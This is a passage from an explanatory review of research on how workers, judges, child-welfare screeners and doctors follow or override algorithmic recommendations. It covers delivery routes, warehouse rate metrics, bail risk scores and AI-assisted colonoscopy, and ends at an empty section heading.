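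Whether an intervention succeeds also depends on the standard used. Schlicker and colleagues propose two: people with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. In their first block, participants were right 81 per cent of the time with an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by accepting everything it recommended. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between detecting errors and the harder aim of "synergy", in which people correct the system's mistakes and trust it when it is right, so that the two together outperform either alone. A reviewer who catches two more of the system's mistakes but overrules it on three more cases that it had right has got better at detecting errors while moving further from synergy.

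## Field evidence from delivery, warehouse and shop work

In most experiments, people who reject advice risk losing at most a small payment. Workers who reject it can lose time or their job, or avoid a plan that would have failed. Workplace records show how often people depart from a plan, but not whether those who follow it agree with it or are afraid to depart from it, so researchers have had to ask them.

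Li and Phillips (2018), in *Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery*, analysed a year of deliveries by a large soft-drinks company in Mexico and the United States. Crews departed from the planned order of stops on 75 per cent of 55,525 routes. This is a share of routes, not of deliveries as other researchers have reported, so a crew that changed a small part of the order counts the same as one that ignored the plan. On the routes that differed, though, an average of 55 per cent of the legs departed from the plan.

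In these two countries, how often crews departed from the planned route was a poor guide to how much distance they added. Crews in the United States departed from the plan on 80 per cent of routes, but this made the straight-line distance between their stops only 1.7 per cent longer. Crews in Mexico did so on 46 per cent of routes and added 12.1 per cent.

Li and Phillips conclude that the departures added no economic value. Their measure can't fully support this, because it leaves out traffic, opening hours and time. A crew that drives slightly further to reach a shop before it closes may avoid a second visit. Li and Phillips also removed depots and months with no recorded departures, because they thought the data were probably faulty. If some of those crews did follow the plan, the true rate of departures is below 75 per cent.

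### Couriers who go to the nearest stop

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, used six months of records from the Chinese logistics company Cainiao, covering 1.4 million parcels in Shanghai. They didn't know what guidance the couriers had, if any, so they calculated a best route by training a model to predict how long each leg would take and then searching for the order with the lowest total time. Each time a courier chose a stop, they compared it with the next stop on the best route from where she was. If she went elsewhere, they calculated a new best route from the stop she had chosen.

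The couriers' choices matched the calculated ones 47 per cent of the time. The couriers may never have seen the calculated route, so the other 53 per cent is not an override rate. With two parcels left, their choices matched 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. With 14 or more left, they matched less than 30 per cent of the time, but random choice would have matched about 7 per cent of the time at most.

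Distance was the best predictor of where a courier went next. Couriers were 1.65 times as likely to choose a stop on the calculated route as a similar stop off it. But if the stop on the route was more than about 37 per cent further away than another, in both distance and time, they were more likely to choose the nearer one. They favoured nearby stops even more in the evening rush hour and when they had many parcels left. They also tended to clear stops at the edge of their remaining area, which left a smaller area to cover.

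Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul then estimated how much longer the couriers' routes were than the best ones, using the model's predicted times for both.

| Routes | Extra time, median | Extra time, average | At least as fast as the best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 91% | 6.2% |
| Couriers with more than 11 days' work | 54% | 83% | 6.2% |
| Couriers with 11 days or fewer | 55% | 125% | 6.5% |
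| Shorter routes | 29% | 86% | 11.5% |
| Longer routes | 80% | 97% | 0.2% |

They conclude that departures slow couriers down more when the couriers are inexperienced. The medians hardly differ, however, so the gap in the averages comes from a minority of very slow routes. New couriers seem to make very bad choices more often, though their typical choices are about as good as anyone else's.

Couriers could probably have saved less than the estimated 54 per cent. At the median, the routes they drove took 51 per cent longer than the model predicted. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul take this as a sign that couriers weren't cleverly avoiding traffic, but it also means the model was often badly wrong. A search for the fastest route tends to select legs whose times the model underestimates, so the chosen route would take longer on the road than predicted. The model also included no information about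 the customers, so a courier who went out of her way to catch someone before they left for work would appear inefficient in these data.

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul suggest that companies show couriers only two or three good next stops and hide the rest. This would rule out the worst choices, and couriers would "still feel that they have some control". They say someone should test the idea first. It might well save time, but couriers could feel more in control even though they had less control than before. A courier who wants to finish near home would lose that option unless it happened to be on the short list, as in the four-stop example.

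### Packers who choose a bigger box

Packers in Alibaba's warehouses get instructions from software on which items to put in which box, and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, and that doing so slowed packing.

They distinguish two reasons why workers deviate from the software's solution. In an "information deviation", the worker has information that the software lacks and finds a better solution. For example, the software may have calculated that a set of items fits into a box when it doesn't. In a "complexity deviation", the software's solution would work, but the worker can't carry it out exactly or doesn't think it is worth the effort. Fitting eight awkwardly shaped items into the smallest possible box is hard, so the worker may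 use a larger one.

Sun and colleagues addressed the box switching by changing Alibaba's software rather than by penalising workers. The new version predicts which packages a worker is likely to move to a larger box and adjusts the instructions for them in advance. They tested it in a large experiment that randomly assigned orders to the old or the new software. For the targeted packages, workers switched to a larger box 23.8 per cent of the time under the new software, compared with 29.5 per cent under the old, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

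This is some of the best evidence in the field, because random assignment shows that the new instructions caused the change. The effect applies only to the targeted packages, so the saving across the whole warehouse must have been smaller. The old software tended to choose small boxes because they take up less space and material, so the time saved has to be weighed against any extra space that the new instructions use.

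The experiment also shows why a falling override rate can be good for workers. They rejected fewer instructions because the instructions were closer to what they would have done anyway. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the system tracked the workers a little better, although it learned from their behaviour without anyone having to ask for their reasons. But a manager could have produced the same fall by threatening to dock people's pay.

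### Radiologists who reorder their queue

Couriers and packers have limited time to think about each choice. Radiologists have more training and arguably more to gain from setting their own order, but they also lose time by doing so. In *Discretionary Task Ordering*, Ibanez, Clark and colleagues studied 2.4 million readings of medical images at a large practice where doctors were expected to take cases in order of arrival. Doctors often jumped ahead to cases that were similar to the last one or that they expected to finish quickly, and did so more as they gained experience.

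Doctors who take cases out of order might be slower for some other reason, for example because they do it on difficult days. Ibanez and colleagues accounted for this by using the practice's random assignment of cases to doctors' queues. Some queues contained more tempting cases than others, which gave doctors more reason to depart from the order whatever their day was like. The researchers concluded that reordering itself reduced productivity. Pearson, in *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time*, reports that it increased reading time by 13 per cent, or 2,494 hours a year for the practice, and that annual profits would have been 3 per cent higher without it.

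A doctor who has just read five chest scans should be readier for a sixth, and similar cases did help when they happened to follow one another in the queue. But when doctors searched for similar cases themselves, the time they spent choosing outweighed the gain. The regressions in the study's online appendix imply that when a doctor took a case out of order, it took roughly 6 per cent longer if she chose it for its similarity to the last one, and roughly 15 per cent longer if she chose it as the quickest. These figures don't account for experience, which reduced the delay but didn't eliminate it.

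The obvious remedy is for the software to group similar cases. The doctors would benefit from repetition and lose only the freedom to choose their next case, which slowed them down. The study measured speed, so it doesn't show whether they would like this. A tired doctor who picks an easy case may be getting a rest she needs, and a measure of speed can't show whether she then reads the next case more accurately.

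Pay may also influence which cases doctors pick. According to Imaging Technology News, hospitals typically pay radiologists a salary, but those who work remotely often earn a fixed amount per task, however long it takes. Doctors paid per task have a reason to pick the cases that pay best for the time they take. According to Medical Xpress (2023), research on more than 2.1 million imaging studies read by 115 radiologists gives evidence that an intense focus on productivity may worsen the service to hospitals and patients. If so, doctors may read cases in a harmful order as much because of how they are paid as because they are free to choose.

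### Buyers and shop managers who overrule advice

A retailer can measure the value of an override more directly by applying it in some places and ignoring it in others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an American car-parts retailer that did this. Its software recommended removing poorly selling products from the shelves. The company's buyers, who worked at headquarters and chose stock for many stores, rejected more than half of the recommendations.

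George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes the trial, in which the retailer followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and the software's in a random selection of others. It ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. Stores that followed the buyers made 5.77 per cent less profit, but for products new to the market, the buyers' decisions raised profit by more than 23 per cent. The buyers' decisions lowered profit overall because most car parts are not new.

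The software had no sales history for new parts, but buyers could ask their contacts at the manufacturers which ones were failing. Manufacturers know this early because dealers handle most replacements during a car's warranty period and order the parts directly from them. A rule that let buyers decide on new parts and left old ones to the software would keep most of the benefit of both. Buyers would make fewer decisions, but only ones where they could help.

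*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar mixture at Zalando, an online fashion retailer where three of the four authors worked. An algorithm sets the discount on each product in each country. Category managers, who know their part of the fashion market well, can replace it with a larger discount, but each replacement is the same for every country. A second group of managers then approves the changes in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts suits their country, but don't consider individual prices.

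In a first experiment with 32,000 products, the company blocked some of the overrides it expected to do worst, and profits rose. In a second experiment with 650,000 products, it blocked all overrides. Revenue fell, but profits didn't change significantly, because the managers' better overrides had roughly made up for their worse ones.

Huelden and colleagues recommend blocking only the price overrides that seem likely to do badly. This should pay on average, but their test compares the profit margin expected at the manager's price with the margin expected at the algorithm's. A manager who has spotted a trend that isn't yet in the data could fail this test because the expected margins don't account for that trend. She could still enter a different price, but it would take effect only if it passed the test.

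According to *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers with an automatic ordering system also changed the timing of orders, delaying those it recommended and rushing to place those it didn't. Their aims may have differed from what the software was designed to achieve. Customers complain to the manager about empty shelves, while the cost of excess stock appears in someone else's accounts. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied managers at the clothing chain Zara, who could adopt or reject a recommended clearance price in each of seven campaigns (IESE Business School, 2023). The managers followed the advice more often when they thought stock was scarce, which Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul take as a sign that people may pursue a different target from the algorithm's.

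Ignoring advice doesn't always cost money. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite a field experiment by Kawaguchi in which workers who stocked vending machines often ignored recommendations about which products to sell, and did no worse. They followed the algorithm more when it took their own beliefs into account.

Discretion seems to help when workers know something relevant that the software can't detect, such as which car part is failing or which box won't close. It tends to add time or expense when they lack such knowledge and are mainly rearranging their work. But the researchers measured these losses against the employer's aims. If a courier takes ten minutes longer because she stops to eat with a friend, she has used her agency, but a study of route times records only the ten minutes her employer lost.

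### Rates and penalties in Amazon's warehouses

The people in these studies could depart from the plan and usually keep their jobs. Li and Phillips thought it unlikely that the soft-drinks company enforced its routes at all. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) describe workplaces where workers had much less freedom to depart from the plan. Cheon spent two years following three online communities of workers at Amazon's fulfilment centres, the warehouses where staff store, pick and pack orders. She also interviewed 16 workers from 16 sites in 12 American states.

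Amazon measures most of these workers by their "rate", the number of items they handle per hour. Their scanners record each item, shelf and container, and the time between one scan and the next. Workers who miss the rate may face discipline or dismissal. According to posts in the online communities, the standard for new pickers was over 200 items an hour, and 420 in peak season.

A high target rate removes slack from the work. Suppose a picker can keep up a pace of one item every eight seconds. At 200 items an hour, the target allows her 18 seconds per item, so she gains ten seconds on each and can make up for a two-minute pause within 12 items. At 420 an hour, the target allows about 8.6 seconds, so she gains little more than half a second per item and needs 210 items, or 28 minutes at full speed, to make up for the same pause. She is still allowed to stretch, help a colleague or look for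 a better path, but the higher rate leaves her almost no time to do so.

Even official breaks can use up slack. One worker said that a 15-minute break counted against the rate, so people sped up afterwards to make up the time. The worker also said that a manager could treat 99.6 per cent of the rate as underperformance if there was no good excuse.

A separate limit applies to gaps between scans. If the system records more than about three to five minutes without activity, it logs "time off task", and the worker may have to explain the gap to a manager. One interviewee said that more than two hours of it meant instant dismissal. A worker therefore can't freely use the time she has saved. Even if she is 20 minutes ahead of her target, she may have to explain a ten-minute rest.

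Workers are punished under both limits for things they didn't do. Scanners log workers out without warning, and a stopped conveyor belt lowers the rate of everyone who depends on it. The system also takes little account of how hard a task is, so a worker who gets large, awkward items looks slower than one who gets small ones. A worker who departs from the instructions for a good reason therefore risks both that her idea will fail and that the system will record it wrongly.

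### Managers who can correct the record

Managers at these warehouses decide whether to accept a worker's explanation, and they can edit the data. Some interviewees said that a good relationship with a manager helped keep their records accurate. One described managers who hid hours in the system to improve their own figures. Cheon and Erickson conclude that workers felt subordinate to both the software and the managers, and that the managers were the unpredictable ones. The EU's platform-work directive requires a human to make decisions such as dismissals, but these interviews suggest that human decisions can seem arbitrary too.

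Findings differ for ride-hailing drivers, who deal mainly with an app. Cheon and Erickson cite work in which drivers reported having more control over people than over machines. They also cite a finding that platform workers without a human manager can feel more autonomous while becoming more dependent on the platform. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul summarise a 2022 study by Cameron, in which Uber and Lyft drivers who focused on their customers tended to believe that the dispatching software matched them well with passengers. Drivers who focused on efficiency more often thought it was flawed and skewed.

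An experiment at an Alibaba warehouse suggests that some workers prefer to have a machine assign their work. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, studied pickers, who collect goods from the shelves. For 15 days, half of them scanned a code to get each list of items from a machine, while the other half got their lists from a person. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups, so neither had easier work.

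Workers who got their lists from the machine rated the process as fairer, by about one standard deviation, and picked 16 to 18 per cent more efficiently. This is a large effect for such a small change. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the experiment had only 50 workers, but they completed nearly 4,500 lists, and a second experiment with other workers gave similar results. The workers were paid by the hour, so they had no direct financial reason to speed up. Gains were largest among workers who cared most about fairness.

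The experiment can't show whether the machine encouraged workers or the human distributor discouraged them. A worker who gets a long list from a person may suspect favouritism and slow down. The experiment also doesn't show that workers want less choice, because neither group could choose. Before it began, pickers took a printed list from a pile on a table, which may have left them slightly more freedom than either new arrangement. The result is better evidence that people dislike depending on a manager's whims than that they like being managed by software, which fits the Amazon interviews quite well.

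### Tricks that keep the rate up

Amazon's workers use what they call "tricks" to get around the system. A picker who is given a path with widely spaced items can log out of her scanner for five minutes. Because nobody is working on those orders, the system reassigns them to someone else, and when she logs back in she will probably get a better path. This restores some choice over her work, but a colleague gets the bad path.

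Other tricks change the sequence of a task. Under the system, a worker with ten copies of a book is supposed to scan one, put it on the shelf, scan the shelf, and repeat this nine more times. One worker instead scanned the same book and the shelf ten times in a row, then put all ten copies away together. Another printed the barcodes for items and their locations and scanned them while standing still, so she didn't have to keep walking back and forth. Some pickers who can choose their tasks start with items like chocolate bars, which raise their rate quickly and leave more time for heavy boxes later.

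Workers also use tricks to rest. Pickers open a menu on the screen before going to the toilet so that the time away doesn't count towards the gap since their last scan. Two friends at neighbouring stations can take turns scanning an item for each other every two or three minutes. Workers without chairs sit on cases of bottled water.

Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks using the work of the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory and noticed that he and his colleagues made a game of beating their production quota. The game made a dull job bearable and gave them a sense of skill, but it also made them work harder for the company, and playing it meant accepting the quota. Many of the Amazon tricks are similar, since they help workers meet the target without challenging it. Cheon and Erickson think Amazon is unlikely to act against the tricks they describe, because most of them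 serve its interest in high rates.

By the definition used here, the tricks give workers only a little agency. A worker who puts ten books away at once has found a better method and can use it, but she can't use the time she saves as she likes, and she may have to hide what she is doing. There was also little sign of workers acting together to change the rates. Cheon and Erickson suggest that this may be because the system measures each person separately, or because Amazon monitors and obstructs attempts to organise.

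### Why the records and the interviews differ

The delivery records and the Amazon interviews come from different jobs, so they don't contradict each other. A soft-drinks crew that reordered its stops seems to have faced no penalty, while a picker who falls behind may lose her job. The difference is as much between employers as between kinds of work. If the campaigning UPS drivers described earlier were right about how managers treated drivers who didn't follow the computed order, some delivery drivers have had much less freedom than the soft-drinks crews.

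The employers also check their workers at different intervals. A courier whose company checks only whether she has delivered everything by the evening can lose 20 minutes in the morning and make them up by lunchtime. A picker whose scanner reports a gap after a few minutes can't do this, even if she works just as fast over the whole day. Two workers with the same total slack can therefore have very different choice sets, depending on how often their employers check them.

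The contrast comes partly from the methods. Delivery records include every change in the order of stops, many of which no courier would regard as an exercise of freedom. Interviews are better at showing which options people considered and gave up, and why. But Cheon found her sixteen interviewees in online forums where workers often discussed their difficulties, and most of the interviewees were in their twenties. Many others refused to talk to her, some because of confidentiality agreements with Amazon. Her interviews can explain how the pressure works, but a sample recruited in this way can't show how common it is, even within Amazon.

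Records can also fail to show departures from instructions. The worker who scans one book ten times before shelving any books produces the same record as a very fast worker who follows every instruction, so a researcher with only the scanner data would conclude that she complied perfectly. The Shanghai records have the opposite problem, since they may count a choice as a departure when the person who made it had no plan from which to depart.

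To learn why its staff follow the plan, an employer could suspend the penalties for a randomly chosen group for a few months. If those workers began to change the order of their tasks, fear of the penalties had probably been stopping them. If they didn't, they probably had other reasons for following the plan.

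## Records of decisions in courts, welfare offices and hospitals

Courts and welfare offices often record both what a tool recommended and what the official decided, so anyone with the records can calculate how often officials override the tool. This override rate proves little by itself, as with the two housing caseworkers described earlier. If a tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and two reviewers each override it 30 times, one may correct 30 errors, leaving 20 wrong decisions. The other may correct five errors but reverse 25 correct recommendations, leaving 70 wrong decisions.

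If a reviewer makes $n$ overrides and $c$ of them are right, $50 - c + (n - c)$, or $50 + n - 2c$, errors remain. Review therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. A very low override rate is a little more informative, because a reviewer who overrides only five recommendations leaves at least 45 of the tool's 50 errors. Even then, we need to know how often the tool is wrong. Experimenters know this when they plant the wrong advice themselves, but a judge who keeps a man in jail until his trial never learns whether he would have turned up in court.

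### Recommendations to Kentucky's judges

After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the terms for the defendant's release before trial. The judge may require cash bail, a deposit the defendant must usually pay to get out. Many courts give judges a risk score, based mainly on age and criminal record, that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again.

Kentucky's judges already had risk scores in June 2011, when a new policy began recommending that they not set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Using Kentucky as a case study, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) stress that the effects of such tools depend on how judges use them. According to The Intercept (2020), more than half of the initial benefit in Kentucky had disappeared by the start of 2016. Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

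In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) examined judges' bail decisions from 2011 to 2013 and estimated that a new policy of recommending leniency for defendants at low or moderate risk raised lenient decisions for that group by 50 per cent. High-risk defendants received no such recommendation, and Albright based the estimate on a comparison of how the two groups' treatment changed.

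Part of that increase occurred because the policy also required judges to consider the scores, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated how often judges had used the scores before the policy by comparing defendants on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. If judges treated the two groups differently, they must have been using the label. On this test, they had used it in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the cases in which they hadn't, Albright estimates that the recommendations alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

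Albright's percentages are relative, and they measure judges' decisions rather than releases from jail. Some defendants would have paid bail and left under either policy. The result still matters to designers of such tools because the recommendation changed decisions without giving most judges new information about the defendant.

Judges also followed the recommendations differently for Black and white defendants, which an average override rate would not show. According to The Intercept, a 2019 study found that judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2023) found that the recommendations widened the gap in leniency between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

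### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

In Kentucky, researchers had to infer what judges would have done without the recommendations. Two American trials allowed a direct comparison by using chance to decide when judges saw them. Both used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores a defendant on nine factors and, with a set of local rules, recommends a decision to the judge. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where court staff calculated the PSA for every case but showed it to the judge only if the case number was even. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from Utah, where chance decided whether the judge saw the PSA for a given defendant.

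Staff or software calculated the recommendation even when the judge didn't see it, so the researchers could count how often the judge's decision differed from it in those cases. The table gives these rates, worked out from the published counts. The Dane County figures come from the interim data analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| | Dane County, PSA hidden | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
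|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail, when the PSA favoured release without it | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Release without cash bail, when the PSA favoured something stricter | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |
| All disagreements | 30% | 24% | 58% | 52% |

Judges in Dane County agreed with the PSA's recommendation about 76 per cent of the time when they saw it, and would have agreed about 70 per cent of the time without seeing it. A manager who looked only at cases with the PSA might mistake all of this agreement for deference. In both places, showing the recommendation changed roughly six decisions in 100.

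When they disagreed with the PSA, Dane County's judges were mostly more lenient and Utah's were much harsher. So a high override rate can mean more freedom for defendants in one court and less in another.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA left the accuracy of bail decisions in Dane County unchanged. Following the tool automatically would have tended to make decisions worse, mostly by imposing cash bail on people who would have stayed out of trouble. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that the first analysis of the trial was limited to a single judge.

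The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, January 2024), found clearer changes for some groups. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, the share released without cash bail fell from 58 to 45 per cent when the PSA was available. But across all defendants, 28 per cent of the PSA group and 27 per cent of the others were accused of a new crime before their case ended, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

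Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations, which are that the scores separated risky from safe defendants poorly in Dane County and that bail itself did little to prevent misconduct. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to pay bail. If that figure applies to the high-scoring group, moving 13 in every 100 of its members to cash bail would prevent misconduct by fewer than one of those 100. The people reviewing the tool may have had real authority but almost no influence over whether defendants misbehaved.

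*Triage Score* adds that a risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but a judge also needs to know whether bail would change that. Some people would stay out of trouble with or without bail, and some would reoffend either way. Bail might prevent others from committing a crime, or lead them to commit one, for instance if they lose their jobs while in jail. The right decision can therefore differ for two defendants with identical scores, and a judge may be right to override even a perfectly accurate score.

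In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on such tools and concluded that they have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 at separating defendants who will misbehave from those who won't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A tool that scores 0.7 ranks a randomly chosen pair, one from each group, in the wrong order three times in ten, which leaves judges plenty of room to improve on it, at least in principle.

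### Which judges gain by overriding

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined whether judges improve on the algorithm's recommendations, using 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

A strict judge will have fewer released defendants who misbehave than a lenient one, even if she is worse at predicting who will misbehave. To separate skill from strictness, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 83 of every 100 defendants, they compared those 83 with the 83 whom the algorithm scores as safest. She will do exactly as well as the algorithm if she differs from it only in her cut-off, and better or worse if she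 ranks defendants differently.

But some of those 83 are people she detained, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects almost every study of overrides. The Utah figures show how misleading it can be. Among defendants for whom the PSA favoured release but whose judges hadn't seen it, 14.0 per cent of those given cash bail were later rearrested, compared with 9.8 per cent of those released without it. The records can't establish whether the judges spotted real danger that the tool missed or bail made matters worse, and time in jail, when nobody can be rearrested, may have hidden further differences.

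Angelova and colleagues got around the problem because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants, and the lenient ones released people whom the strict ones would have detained. The researchers traced how misconduct rose as judges released more people, and used this to estimate what would happen if judges released everyone below a given score. The estimate depends on extending the trend beyond what any judge did, although several ways of extending it gave similar results. Without using the random assignment, they could say only that between 0 and 98 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

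An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct among defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, much like the two reviewers in the example at the start. Their experience and politics were also similar, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The difference in their results seems to come from how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the worse ones gave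 more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

These results are a strong argument against giving every judge the same freedom to override the algorithm, but not for taking that freedom away from all of them. Automating the decisions would reduce misconduct on average, but the court would lose what its best judges add. To let only those judges override, the court would first have to identify them, and knowing how often each judge overrides wouldn't help it do that.

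The comparison also works because the law in that city tells bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, whereas judges can consider other things when sentencing. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises a study by Stevenson and Doleac of risk scores in Virginia, where judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. The judges may have accepted the prediction but thought, as many people do, that youth is a reason for mercy even if it also makes another offence more likely. They used the scores less over time, and public safety didn't improve as hoped. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions in which judges using the tool gave markedly less jail time, but still appeared to treat Black offenders more harshly.

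### Child-welfare screeners who saw the wrong scores

In these court studies, nobody knew which recommendations were mistaken. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created conditions closer to those of a laboratory experiment. Screeners there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send someone to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

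For some time, the database wrongly returned zeros for some of the facts the tool used, so screeners saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Most errors were small, but some moved a call across the mandatory threshold.

Screeners took some account of the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it was introduced, but chose different ones. Among calls whose corrected score warranted the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

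Screeners were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls shown with a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher for investigation, and around 30 per cent of the rest. The visits mostly supported their judgement, as social workers offered services in more than half of the underrated cases they investigated and in only 15 per cent of the others. Even when the displayed prediction was more than 12 points too low, screeners sent the most serious calls for investigation as often as if the tool had flagged them.

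Screeners did less well when the score was too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls labelled mandatory and 57 per cent of those given that label wrongly, so they followed a wrong label less often, but still more than half the time. They would have investigated some of the wrongly labelled families anyway, so the 57 per cent isn't a rate of commission errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues found little sign that screeners discounted inflated scores below the mandatory range.

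A score is "wrong" here if it differs from what the tool would have calculated with the right data. The corrected score could also be wrong about a child, and nobody visited the families whose calls the screeners dismissed. The result is still unusually good evidence that people can catch a machine's errors in real work, because the fault was accidental and the screeners were handling real calls.

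Officials in Maryland sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended. Albright cites research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl which found that these errors changed the sentences judges passed. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges were more likely to follow a mistakenly light recommendation for a violent offence, and tended to discount a mistakenly heavy one.

Officials may also keep following a tool after someone has changed what it recommends. Albright cites Hausman's 2024 study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which decides whether to detain people facing deportation. The agency's release rate fell by half after its tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the missing recommendation may not explain the whole fall, but the agency's officials showed much less independence than Allegheny's screeners.

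### Doctors with guidelines, scans and colonoscopies

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the task helps determine whether people rely on software too much or too little. Most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where the answer could in principle be established now, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Researchers have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasting, where even the best method is often wrong. Hospitals do both kinds of work, so doctors might defer to software when they read an image but resist a rule about whom to treat.

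Angelova and colleagues cite similar evidence from medicine. Abaluck and colleagues studied doctors treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and found that most departures from the guidelines had no measurable justification in how patients would respond to treatment. Many doctors, like most of the bail judges, did no better than if they had departed at random. But departures can also reflect knowledge. Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they understand when a guideline doesn't apply.

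For images, Angelova and colleagues cite a study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues. Seeing an algorithm's predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average, unless they also had information about the patient's circumstances. This suggests that they didn't simply defer to the algorithm, because always copying an accurate algorithm would have improved their accuracy.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Numerous trials have shown that AI which marks suspicious spots on the screen raises this rate. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed study, looked instead at examinations done without AI at four Polish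 centres. It compared those from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those from the three months after, 1,443 patients in all.

After doctors had been exposed to AI, their adenoma detection rate without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower following exposure. Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025) notes that the doctors were experienced, which makes the result more worrying than if they had been trainees.

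Nobody assigned these patients or doctors at random. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall, because other factors may have influenced it. For example, staff may use AI for the patients they are most worried about, and doctors would then find fewer adenomas in the remaining examinations even if their skills had not declined. Adjusting for age and sex only partly corrects for this. A busier schedule could also lower detection. Scimex reports that the researchers stressed the limits of an observational study and called for more research.

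Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. After only three months, they seem more likely to have got used to a screen that points out growths than to have forgotten how to recognise them. A doctor who searches less thoroughly out of habit might recover within days of being told, while one who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma would need retraining. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, have all of them examine comparable patients without it some months later, and test whether a reminder removes any difference between the groups.

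The fall in detection without AI also has to be weighed against any gain with it. If a hospital uses AI in half of its examinations and detection drops by six points in the other half, AI must raise detection by at least six points where it is used, or patients as a whole will be worse off. A hospital that uses AI in every examination is unaffected by the fall until the system breaks down, which is the situation that concerned Bainbridge.

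### Workload, approval and blame

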